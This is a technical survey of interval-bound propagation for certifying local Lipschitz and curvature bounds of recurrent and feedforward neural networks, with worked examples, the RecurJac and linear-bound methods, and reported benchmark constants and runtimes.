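# Interval-bound propagation for certifying the local Lipschitz and curvature behaviour of recurrent neural networks

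## Recurrent networks, sensitivity and interval arithmetic

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as a sentence or a series of sensor readings, one element at a time, and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Interval-bound propagation (IBP) proves properties of a neural network over a whole range of inputs at once by replacing every number in the computation with a lower and an upper bound. Applying the same procedure to the network's first and second derivatives gives proven limits on how fast the output can change, and how sharply it can bend, when the input is perturbed. Most of these methods began with feedforward networks, which pass each input once through a fixed stack of layers and keep no state.

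### The recurrent cell and its unrolling

The cell is the function that a recurrent network applies at every step. In the simplest case it is

hₜ = φ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the input vector at step t, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the step before, W and U are weight matrices and b is a vector of constants. The activation function φ acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training fixes W, U and b, and the network then uses the same three at every step. The first hidden state h₀ is usually zero, and a final linear layer turns the last hidden state into the output, for instance one score per class.

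Unrolling means writing the network, for a sequence of fixed length, as a feedforward network with one copy of the cell per step. For two steps, picture two copies side by side. The left copy takes in h₀ and x₁ and produces h₁. An arrow carries h₁ to the right copy, which also takes in x₂ and produces h₂, and the output layer reads h₂. No arrow runs backwards. As a single formula,

h₂ = φ(W φ(W h₀ + U x₁ + b) + U x₂ + b).

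Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats the looped graph of a recurrent network as shorthand for an infinite family of loop-free graphs, one for each sequence length. The number of iterations equals the input length, so it is known before the network runs, which is not true of loops in ordinary programs. Methods built for feedforward networks therefore carry over to the unrolled network, except that its layers share weights and each layer receives new input. A proof about the unrolled network covers only the sequence length for which it was unrolled.

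Many recurrent networks add gates to the cell. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the cell recomputes at each step and multiplies, coordinate by coordinate, into another vector to control how much of each coordinate passes through. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the cell state, alongside the hidden state. One gate controls how much of the old cell state is kept, another how much new material is added, and a third how much of the result appears in the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state. One of its gates blends the old hidden state with a newly computed candidate, and the other controls how much the old hidden state influences that candidate. In both designs, the gates depend on the previous hidden state and the current input.

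A diagonal state-space layer is simpler. Each coordinate of its state follows hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + vₜ, where aₜ is a decay factor and vₜ is what the layer adds at that step, and no matrix mixes the coordinates. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study several such layers, including Mamba, an architecture for long sequences. In Mamba, aₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the layer's input but never on its state. The derivative of the new state with respect to the old one is therefore aₜ, whereas in an LSTM or a GRU that derivative changes with the state.

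### Measuring sensitivity

For a network with n input numbers and m output numbers, the Jacobian is the m × n matrix of first derivatives of each output with respect to each input. When the input is a sequence, n counts every coordinate of every element. Each output has its own Hessian, the n × n matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how that output's first derivatives change with the input.

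A local Lipschitz constant is a number L such that, for any two inputs in a stated region, the distance between the outputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, take the region to be a ball around one input and count any such L as a local Lipschitz constant, so a network has many of them, and a smaller one gives a tighter bound. If the region is convex and the function is differentiable there, the largest norm the Jacobian reaches in the region is a valid L. Similarly, a curvature bound is a number M that the norm of the Hessian never exceeds in the region. Both definitions depend on the choice of norm.

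Curvature bounds make most sense for smooth activations such as tanh. A network of rectified linear units (ReLU, the function max(0, z)) is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. A bound of zero would miss all the changes in slope, which occur where the pieces meet.

A local Lipschitz constant can give a much tighter bound than a global one, as tanh shows. The slope of tanh is steepest at 0, where it equals 1, so the best Lipschitz constant over the whole line is 1. Between 2 and 3, the slope is never more than 0.071. If the input is 2.5 and may move by up to 0.5 either way, the global constant bounds the change in output by 0.5, and the local constant bounds it by 0.035. The largest possible change is 0.023.

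A curvature bound narrows the gap a little further. On the same interval, the second derivative of tanh is at most 0.136 in absolute value, compared with 0.77 over all real inputs. The slope at 2.5 is 0.027, so a linear approximation from that point changes by at most 0.0133. The curve departs from this line by at most ½ × 0.136 × 0.5² = 0.0170, so the total change is at most 0.030.

In a recurrent network, the difference between local and global slope bounds compounds with each time step. A standard global bound multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices by the steepest possible slope of each activation, which Zhang and colleagues describe as very loose, especially over a small region. For a simple cell whose weight matrix has norm 1.5, a global slope of 1 gives a bound of 1.5²⁰, or roughly 3,300, after twenty steps. If every slope provably stays below 0.5 in the region of interest,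 the factor per step falls to 0.75 and the bound after twenty steps is about 0.003. Bounding the hidden states can therefore prove that a perturbation dies away when the global bound would allow it to grow.

### Why testing is not enough

Sampling many pairs of nearby inputs and keeping the largest ratio of output change to input change gives only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues note that this kind of sampling usually gives an underestimate, and that estimates corrected using extreme-value statistics can still be too low, particularly when the input has many dimensions.

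Even a large sample cannot by itself yield guaranteed bounds, because a network's output can change a lot within a very small region, as Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) point out in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*. Three ReLU units are enough to build a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is zero everywhere except for a tent of height 1 and width 0.0008. A thousand evenly spaced samples can all miss the tent, giving an estimated Lipschitz constant of 0 when the true one is 2,500.

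Deliberately searching for bad inputs works better than sampling at random, and finding one proves that a network is not robust, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a small network for handwritten digits that looks robust on an image of an eight. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping every pixel within 0.1 of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an allowed image that the network classified as a two.

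Finding the exact worst case generally takes too much computation. Even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, computing the largest gradient (measured by the sum of its absolute entries) is NP-complete. Zhang and colleagues credit this result to Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. IBP instead computes an upper bound on the true value, though the bound may be loose.

### Interval arithmetic

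Interval arithmetic is much older than deep learning. Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* appeared in 1966. According to Alefeld's *Ramon E. Moore and 45 Years of Interval Analysis*, it was the first to bring together what Moore and others had found on the subject. Numerical analysts used interval arithmetic to track rounding and measurement errors.

Interval arithmetic has been used on neural networks under the name IBP since 2018. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) trained networks with similar bounds. Gowal and colleagues showed that plain intervals, which take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through a feedforward network, could beat more elaborate methods if the network was trained carefully.

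An interval [l, u] is the set of all numbers from l to u. An operation on two intervals should return every result of applying that operation to one number from each. For the operations a network needs, the endpoints are enough to compute this.

| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | [l, u] + [l′, u′] = [l + l′, u + u′] | [1, 2] + [−3, 5] = [−2, 7] |
| Subtraction | [l, u] − [l′, u′] = [l − u′, u − l′] | [1, 2] − [−3, 5] = [−4, 5] |
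| Scaling by a constant k | [kl, ku] if k ≥ 0, [ku, kl] if k < 0 | −2 · [1, 3] = [−6, −2] |
| Multiplication | smallest and largest of ll′, lu′, ul′, uu′ | [−1, 1] · [−3, −2] = [−3, 3] |
| Increasing function φ | [φ(l), φ(u)] | tanh([0, 1]) = [0, 0.762] |

Interval multiplication requires all four endpoint products because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of the bounds. In the table's example, multiplying lower by lower and upper by upper would give 3 and −2, so the lower bound would exceed the upper bound.

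A box is a set of vectors defined by one interval per coordinate. Passing a box through a weight matrix W and bias b takes only scaling and addition. Gowal and colleagues compute the result from the box's centre c and its radius r (half the width in each coordinate). The new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. This takes two matrix products instead of the four that endpoints would need. They apply the activation function to the endpoints, since tanh, the logistic function and ReLU never decrease and the last row of the table therefore applies. These operations are enough to compute one step of the simple cell.

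Bounding derivatives also requires checking whether the input interval of each tanh contains 0. The slope of tanh rises until its input reaches 0 and then falls, so its largest value may lie inside the interval rather than at an endpoint. The chain rule multiplies slopes and weights along every path through the network, so the multiplication rule for intervals is needed as well.

### Soundness

A bound is sound if it contains every value that can occur. This is easy to check for a single operation. For example, if x lies in [l, u] and y lies in [l′, u′], then x + y lies in [l + l′, u + u′].

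The method is practical because chaining sound steps gives a sound result. Suppose F and G are sound interval versions of functions f and g. For any x in the input interval X, g(x) lies in G(X) because G is sound. F is also sound, so f(g(x)) lies in F(G(X)). Repeating this argument along the unrolled network shows that the final interval contains the network's output for every input in the initial interval, without analysing the network as a whole.

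Gründler and colleagues state the general version, known as the Fundamental Theorem of Interval Analysis. The interval version of a function f bounds f on every input box if shrinking the box never takes the output outside its earlier bounds and if the interval version agrees with f on single points. This follows because, for any x in a box K, the interval version returns f(x) on the point x, and that value lies inside what it returns on K. The result assumes exact arithmetic, so a program has to round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up.

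Because the computed bounds are sound, any property they satisfy holds for every input in the box. If they do not satisfy a property, Albarghouthi points out, the property may be false or the bounds may be too wide, and the calculation does not distinguish between these cases.

### The dependency problem

The bounds can be much too wide. For x in [0, 1], the expression x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. This error, called the dependency problem, occurs because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as separate quantities with the same range, so the first could be 0 while the second is 1. Albarghouthi explains the problem geometrically, noting that the points (x, x) form a diagonal line but the smallest box around that line is the full square.

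Equivalent formulas can therefore give different intervals. On [−1, 1] the function x² + x takes values from −0.25 to 2, but evaluating x · x + x by the rules above gives [−2, 2]. Completing the square gives (x + 0.5)² − 0.25, where x occurs only once, and the interval result is exactly [−0.25, 2] if squaring is treated as a single operation. In general, the result is exact when the operations are continuous and every variable occurs only once.

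In a simple recurrent cell with a single hidden unit, each input coordinate appears once in the unrolled formula, so IBP returns the true range of the hidden state after any number of steps. With two hidden units, this usually fails because the same input can appear more than once. Suppose both units compute tanh(x₁) at the first step, with x₁ in [0, 1], and one of them receives their difference at the second. The difference is always 0, but IBP stores a separate interval [0, 0.762] for each unit and returns [−0.762, 0.762].

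Gated cells repeat a variable even within one step. A GRU blends two terms by multiplying one by z and the other by 1 − z, then adding the results. If both terms equal 1 and z can be anything from 0 to 1, the blend is exactly 1, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2]. A recurrent network feeds each interval box into the next step, where the excess width can grow again. The best-known cause of this growth is the wrapping effect, which Xie and Alanwar describe as the enlargement from drawing a new upright box around a rotated one at every step.

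## Stating the property to be certified

Two certificates with the same perturbation size ε can guarantee very different properties. Before computing any bounds, one has to decide which parts of the sequence may change, what state the network starts from, which output matters and how to measure the changes.

### The perturbed region

A common choice is to let every element of the sequence move by up to ε, independently of the others. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, compare this to camera noise, which affects every frame. In text, the least noticeable attack may be the one that changes the fewest words, so they also measure how far a single word can move while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) repeats the test on images, perturbing one frame at a time, for comparison. It then perturbs the whole input, which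 it considers a more natural assumption about an attacker.

Certifying each step separately does not certify the whole sequence. Suppose the margin is 1 and a change at either of two steps can lower it by 0.6. Neither change alone can flip the prediction, but both together may.

Sensor data has several readings at each time step, which adds a choice of which readings to perturb. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, study networks that estimate battery charge and the remaining life of turbine engines. They perturb one reading or all readings, at one time step or all time steps. The size of the perturbation is a percentage of the actual value, so the box is wider where the reading is larger.

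A total budget limits the combined change over the sequence, for instance its Euclidean length. If every number in a sequence of 100 numbers moves by ε, the change has Euclidean length 10ε. A certificate for a total budget of ε therefore leaves out most of the box in which each number may move by up to ε, but a certificate for that box covers every change within the budget.

Words need a different kind of region because a sentence changes by whole words. The network reads each word as an embedding, a vector that represents it. For each position, Xie and Alanwar take the smallest box around the embeddings of the word and up to eight near-synonyms. A 20-word sentence with nine options per position has about 10¹⁹ variants, and a single pass with these boxes covers them all. The boxes also contain vectors that match no word, so certification can fail because of an input that corresponds to no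 actual sentence. They also shrink the boxes towards the original words by a factor between 0 and 1. At any factor below 1, some synonyms may fall outside the boxes, so only a certificate for the full-size boxes guarantees robustness to every substitution.

### The initial state

Many methods fix the initial hidden state. Xie and Alanwar set it to zero, and Lin and Hong (2026) also take it as given in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. This is reasonable for a classifier that starts every sentence from the same state.

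Assuming a fixed initial state is less reasonable in control. A model predictive controller repeatedly uses a model to plan a short way ahead from the latest data. If the model is a recurrent network, it needs a new initial hidden state each time the controller plans, and that state may be wrong. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, point out that an earlier interval method by Guo, Li and Farjudian assumes a fixed initial state and therefore misses this error. Their semidefinite method stacks the initial state and all the inputs into one vector and bounds the output change per unit of Euclidean change in that vector.

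They tested it on 100 networks that predict water levels in a simulated system of three tanks. Sensitivity was highest for short sequences and levelled off after about ten steps. In the worst cases found for 100-step sequences, the two input sequences were identical at first and differed only near the end. Training had kept the norm of the recurrent weight matrix below 1, so errors in the initial state faded, but a controller that restarts every few steps does so before they have faded.

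To let the initial state vary, IBP only has to start from a box for h₀ instead of a single vector. If nothing is known about the state of a tanh network, the box can run from −1 to 1 in every coordinate. The resulting bounds are wider, especially over the first few steps.

### The output

For a classifier, the simplest approach is to bound every score. Lin and Hong certify a prediction if the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class. This test can reject a correct prediction when the scores rise and fall together. Suppose the correct class has score 10x + 1 and the only other class has score 10x, with x between −0.1 and 0.1. The first score ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from −1 to 1, so the ranges overlap even though the first score is always higher by exactly 1.

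Bounding the difference between the scores avoids this. The final layer is linear, so one can subtract its two rows of weights and treat the difference as a single output. The same applies to derivatives. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, note that small Lipschitz constants for the individual scores imply a small one for their difference, but the converse does not hold. In the example, each score has a constant of 10 and the difference has a constant of 0.

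A regression network has no classes, so the user has to specify an allowed output range. Pal and colleagues call such a network robust at a time step if the computed output range lies entirely within the allowed one. They report the percentage of time steps that pass and a softer score that gives credit for partial overlap, although partial overlap does not prove a time step safe.

If a network produces an output at every step, a single constant for the whole output sequence can hide a sensitive step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer give a two-step example in which the inputs change by 4 and 3 and the outputs by 5 and 0. Over the whole sequence, the ratio of output change to input change, measured in Euclidean length, is 5/5 = 1. But the first output depends only on the first input, so its ratio is 5/4 = 1.25. For each sequence length, they therefore compute a constant for the last output, and they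 take the largest of these constants.

### Norms and derivative bounds

The norm determines which perturbations count as small. Limiting the largest absolute coordinate allows a small change in every coordinate, while limiting the sum of the absolute coordinates allows a larger change in a few. Limiting the Euclidean length falls between the two.

Each way of measuring the input change requires a matching way of measuring the gradient, called the dual norm. For a gradient g and an input change δ,

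|g · δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The p-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates for p = 1, the Euclidean length for p = 2, and the largest absolute value of any coordinate for p = ∞. The table applies the rule to g = (3, −4) and a perturbation of size 0.1.

| Measure of the input change | Measure of the gradient | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate | Sum of absolute entries, 7 | 0.7 |
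| Euclidean length | Euclidean length, 5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute coordinates | Largest absolute entry, 4 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the worst perturbation moves both coordinates by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the output. In the last row, it moves only the coordinate with the steepest slope, by the full budget.

For a function with one output, the Jacobian norm that gives a local Lipschitz constant is this dual norm of the gradient (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2018; the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). The region must be convex so that the straight line between any two inputs stays inside it. ReLU networks have corners where the gradient does not exist, so *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) uses the Clarke Jacobian, which allows every slope from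 0 to 1 at the corner.

Interval methods produce a lower and an upper bound for each entry of the Jacobian. Zhang and colleagues keep the larger absolute value of the two, which gives a matrix M whose entry Mⱼₖ is at least |∂fⱼ/∂xₖ| everywhere in the region. Adding up the derivatives along the line between two inputs shows that output j changes by at most

Mⱼ₁|δ₁| + Mⱼ₂|δ₂| + … + Mⱼₙ|δₙ|.

The constants follow from this sum:

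- If no input coordinate moves by more than ε, output j changes by at most ε times the sum of row j. The largest row sum is a Lipschitz constant when the largest coordinate measures both input and output changes.
- If the absolute input changes add up to ε, output j changes by at most ε times the largest entry in row j. The largest entry of M is then a valid constant, still measuring the output by its largest coordinate.
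- For Euclidean length on both sides, the spectral norm of M (the most that M can stretch a vector) is a valid constant. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is easier to compute and never smaller.

For the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), these constants are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.61, and the easier Euclidean bound is 0.68. Because M contains only absolute values, it does not capture any cancellation between positive and negative derivatives.

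For a sequence, it helps to bound the derivatives at each time step separately. Let gₜ be an upper bound on the dual norm of the derivatives with respect to xₜ. If every xₜ may move by ε, the output changes by at most ε(g₁ + … + g_T), where T is the number of steps. If only one xₜ may move by ε, but it could be any of them, the bound is ε times the largest gₜ. For a total Euclidean budget of ε, the bound is ε√(g₁² + … + g_T²). With 100 steps and every gₜ equal to 0.1, these bounds are 10ε, 0.1ε and ε.

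### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Let m(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival, and let x₀ be the original input. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant for m on the ball of radius R around x₀. For any change δ inside that ball,

m(x₀ + δ) ≥ m(x₀) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive while ‖δ‖ is below m(x₀)/L, so the rival cannot overtake at any distance below

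min(R, m(x₀)/L).

If there are several rival classes, we repeat the calculation for each and keep the smallest result. Hein and Andriushchenko proved this guarantee for differentiable classifiers, and it is exact for linear classifiers if R is large enough.

The cap at R is necessary because L says nothing about the slope outside the ball, where the margin may fall faster. A larger ball raises the cap but usually raises L as well. For a margin of 0.6, the trade-off might look like this:

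| R | L on that ball | 0.6/L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Zhang and colleagues certify a larger radius with the same constants by using each one only where it is needed. In the example, the margin falls by at most 0.20 over the first 0.1 and by at most 0.24 over the next 0.1. At least 0.16 remains, and at a slope of 3 it takes another 0.053 to use that up, so the certified radius rises to 0.253.

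This works because the certificate compares perturbed inputs only with x₀, not with each other. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) defines an "anchored" Lipschitz constant that likewise fixes one of the two points. For tanh anchored at 2, this constant is below 0.582, while the global constant is 1.

### Adding a curvature bound

The gradient at x₀ is easy to compute exactly. Write g for its dual norm, and let K be a curvature bound on the ball of radius R, chosen so that |δᵀHδ| ≤ K‖δ‖² for every Hessian H of m in the ball. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives, for any change of size ε ≤ R,

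m(x₀ + δ) ≥ m(x₀) − gε − ½Kε².

The prediction is safe while the right-hand side is positive. Solving for the point where it reaches zero gives the certified radius

min(R, (−g + √(g² + 2K m(x₀))) / K).

Weng, Zhang and colleagues derived this formula in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), although their printed theorem measures the gradient in the wrong norm. K also depends on the norm. If ε limits Euclidean length, K is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian over the ball. If ε limits the largest coordinate, K can be the sum of upper bounds on the absolute values of all the second derivatives.

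In the same example, with g = 1.8 and K = 6 on the ball of radius 0.4, the certified radius is 0.239. This is larger than the 0.20 from a single Lipschitz constant but smaller than the 0.253 from combining several. Entesari and colleagues give the condition for the certified radius to exceed a Lipschitz radius, which here is K below 12.

Neither formula always gives the larger radius. *On Extensions of CLEVER* compares the two on a seven-layer tanh network for small colour images, using constants estimated by sampling rather than proven bounds. The curvature formula gave the larger radius for 82% of images against the second-highest-scoring class, but for only 24% against a randomly chosen class.

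### Bounding outputs, slopes or curvature

Bounding the output directly is enough to prove that a classifier keeps its label throughout a box, or that a forecast stays within limits. But it does not bound how fast the output changes inside the box. For example, the function 0.01 sin(1000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope reaches 10 and its second derivative reaches 10,000.

First-derivative bounds limit how much the output can change between any two inputs in the region, and their signs can show whether it rises or falls. Pal and colleagues describe a monotonicity requirement for estimates of a machine's remaining life, which should only fall as the machine approaches failure. If the derivative of the estimate with respect to a wear measurement is provably negative throughout the region, more wear always lowers the estimate when the other inputs stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues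 use the same idea to rule out stationary points, where every derivative is zero. The region contains no stationary points if at least one derivative is nonzero throughout it.

A curvature bound K limits how quickly the gradient can change, and so limits the error of a linear approximation. It does not limit the slope on its own, since the function 100x has zero curvature but a slope of 100. Combined with the gradient norm g at the centre, it bounds the slope within distance R by g + KR.

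Curvature can also show how close a certificate is to the true limit. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use bounds on the Hessian's eigenvalues to turn the search for the nearest point on the decision boundary into a convex optimisation problem. If the solution lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest boundary point, so the certified radius is exact. This happened in 44% of cases for a two-layer handwritten-digit network and 20% for a four-layer one.

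Entesari and colleagues use curvature to prove that a misclassified input exists. After a step of size ε in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, the margin is at most m(x₀) − gε + ½Kε². If this bound is negative for some ε no larger than the ball's radius, a misclassified input lies within distance ε of x₀. In the example above, K is too large for the bound to be negative at any ε, so the test does not determine whether a misclassified input exists.

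Derivative bounds can also tighten the output bounds. For x − x, the earlier example of the dependency problem, the derivative is 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is constant and evaluating it at any point gives its exact range, 0.

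## Derivative bounds for feedforward networks

A certificate based on a Lipschitz constant needs a proven bound on the Jacobian at every point of a region. For a feedforward network, computing this bound takes two passes. A forward pass bounds the slope of every activation function, and a backward pass multiplies these slope bounds and the weights using the chain rule.

### The Jacobian as a matrix product

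Number the layers from 1 to H. Layer l computes zₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ and then hₗ = φ(zₗ), where h₀ is the input and the last layer has no activation function. The entries of zₗ are the pre-activations, the numbers that enter the activation function. The chain rule gives

J = W_H D_{H−1} W_{H−1} ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where Dₗ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes φ′(zₗ). The weights are constants, so all the uncertainty in the Jacobian comes from the slopes.

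An ordinary IBP forward pass produces an interval for each pre-activation, which determines an interval for the activation function's slope. For a ReLU, the slope is 0 if the pre-activation interval lies below zero, 1 if it lies above zero, and [0, 1] if it contains zero. For tanh, the slope is lowest at the endpoint farther from zero and highest at the nearer endpoint, or at zero if the interval contains it. On [−0.5, 1], for example, the slope of tanh lies between 0.42 and 1.

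The backward pass starts from W_H, which is known exactly, and uses interval arithmetic to multiply by one slope matrix and one weight matrix at a time. The result is a matrix of intervals that contains the Jacobian at every point of the input box. Gründler and colleagues state this algorithm for differentiable activation functions and prove it sound. As before, the largest row sum of absolute bounds is a Lipschitz constant.

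### A three-layer example

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a ReLU network computes

p₁ = ReLU(x), p₂ = ReLU(x + 2), p₃ = ReLU(x + 3)

q₁ = ReLU(2p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃ + 0.5), q₂ = ReLU(−p₁ + 3p₂ + p₃)

f = q₁ + q₂.

The forward pass gives these intervals:

| Unit | Pre-activation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| p₂ | [1, 3] | 1 |
| p₃ | [2, 4] | 1 |
| q₁ | [−3.5, 4.5] | [0, 1] |
| q₂ | [4, 13] | 1 |

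Let s be the slope of q₁ and t the slope of p₁. The derivatives of f with respect to p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 2s − 1, 3 − 2s and 1 + s, so their intervals are [−1, 1], [1, 3] and [1, 2]. Multiplying the first derivative by t leaves its interval unchanged. The derivative of f with respect to x is the sum of this product and the other two derivatives, so it lies in [1, 6], and 6 is a certified Lipschitz constant.

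As x rises from −1 to 1, the slope of f is 3, 4, 3 and then 4, changing at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the true constant is 4. The bound of 6 is too high because of the dependency problem, as interval arithmetic takes s = 1 in the first and third derivatives and s = 0 in the second.

### Splitting the box

One remedy is to cut the input box into pieces, bound the Jacobian on each piece and keep the largest Lipschitz constant. Gründler and colleagues prove that the Jacobian intervals shrink to zero width along with the box if the activation function φ is differentiable and the interval versions of φ and φ′ shrink in the same way. For tanh, the width of the Jacobian intervals is at most a constant times the width of the box.

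They use this to compute integrals of a network's derivatives with guaranteed error bounds. In each round, their program selects the boxes with the largest error bounds until these account for at least a share θ of the total, then splits them. If splitting reduces the error bound on each selected box to at most ρ times its old value, each round multiplies the total by at most 1 − θ(1 − ρ). When θ and ρ are both one half, each round removes at least a quarter of the total error bound. They apply the same scheme to second derivatives.

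Their experiments use networks with only one or two inputs. Halving a box along every axis produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes for n inputs. A sequence of 20 steps with three sensor readings each has 60 inputs, so a single round of halving would produce about 10¹⁸ boxes.

The convergence result does not cover the Jacobian of a ReLU network. In the example, the interval for the slope of q₁ is [0, 1] on any piece with x = 0.5 in its interior, however small. The interval product on that piece stays [1, 6], so the certified constant never falls below 6.

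### RecurJac

RecurJac, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, removes part of this looseness without splitting anything. It uses the fact that if the sign of a derivative is known, so is the slope that makes it largest. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Bound every pre-activation and hence every slope. Zhang and colleagues use methods tighter than IBP for this, but any sound intervals will do.
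2. Bound the entries of W_H D_{H−1} W_{H−1}. Each entry is a sum of slopes multiplied by known numbers. For the upper bound, take the highest slope where the number is positive and the lowest where it is negative. The lower bound reverses the choice.
3. Move back one layer and sort its units by whether the derivative of the output with respect to the unit has a known sign.
4. If the sign is unknown, multiply the derivative's interval by the unit's highest slope and its incoming weight.
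5. If the sign is known, set the slope to its worst value and merge it with the weight matrices on either side. This leaves the Jacobian of a network with one layer fewer, which the algorithm bounds by calling itself.
6. Add the two parts, and repeat from step 3 until the input layer.

In the example, the derivatives with respect to p₂ and p₃ are always positive, so RecurJac adds them before bounding their sum. This gives (3 − 2s) + (1 + s) = 4 − s, which lies in [3, 4]. The derivative with respect to p₁ can have either sign, so its contribution stays at [−1, 1]. The total is [2, 5], which lowers the certified constant from 6 to 5.

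The recursion takes more computation than Fast-Lip, an earlier layer-by-layer method for ReLU networks, by a factor of at most the number of layers. On a ten-layer network for small colour images, with up to 2,048 units per layer, computing one constant took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for Fast-Lip. Running the recursion from the input to the output sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but took one to five hours because it repeats the work for each input coordinate or each first-layer unit.

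For small regions, RecurJac's Lipschitz constants were sometimes orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's, but the gain in certified radius was more modest. On a three-layer network for handwritten digits, the average radius against the class with the second-highest score was 0.023 per pixel with RecurJac and 0.018 with Fast-Lip. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, increased the RecurJac radius to 0.116. For a four-layer network trained the same way, the average radius was 0.074 with RecurJac and 0.042 with Fast-Lip.

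Zhang and colleagues also measured the largest distance from an image within which they could prove that the gradient never vanishes. For a two-layer network, the proof covered every possible input. The distance shrank steadily as they increased the depth to ten layers.

### Linear bounds on the Jacobian

When a derivative y lies in [L, U] with L < 0 < U, and the unit's slope can be anything from 0 to 1, RecurJac bounds their product by the constants L and U. This discards the relation between the product and y. Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use two sloping lines instead:

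−L(y − U)/(U − L) ≤ slope × y ≤ U(y − L)/(U − L).

They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. Because the bounds are functions of y, the algorithm can substitute the formula for y from the next layer and let terms cancel before it computes a numerical range. In the example, y = 2s − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so the upper line is (y + 1)/2 = s. Adding the other two derivatives gives s + 4 − s = 4. The lower line gives 3 in the same way, so the algorithm finds the exact range, [3, 4].

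Their program extends the network's computation graph with the steps that compute the Jacobian and its norm, then propagates linear bounds backwards through the whole graph. RecurJac is the special case that uses constant bounds instead of linear ones wherever a derivative's sign is unknown. It does this even where the unit's slope is known exactly, although the product of the slope and the derivative is then already linear.

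Another option, called branch and bound, is to split on an activation function instead of the input. The program picks a ReLU whose slope is uncertain, bounds the Jacobian once with slope 0 and once with slope 1, and keeps the larger result. It then repeats this on the case with the loosest bound until time runs out. In the example, splitting on q₁ is enough even with plain intervals. The derivative is 4 − t when s = 0 and 3 + t when s = 1, so both cases give [3, 4].

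LipBaB (2021) combined interval bounds with this kind of splitting to find exact Lipschitz constants for small ReLU networks. ExLipBaB (2026) computes them for piecewise linear networks more generally. Its slope matrices need not be diagonal, so one activation can combine several units.

### Measured constants and times

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on image classifiers, measuring both input and output changes by their largest coordinate. The table gives averages over 100 images, computed without branch and bound. The first column of constants gives the product of the layers' norms.

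| Network | Norm product | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time for linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
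| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs. All the networks except the first are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters across the whole image. RecurJac took 0.2 seconds on the first network, much less time than linear bounds. Its original program handles convolutions inefficiently and took 115 seconds on the second network.

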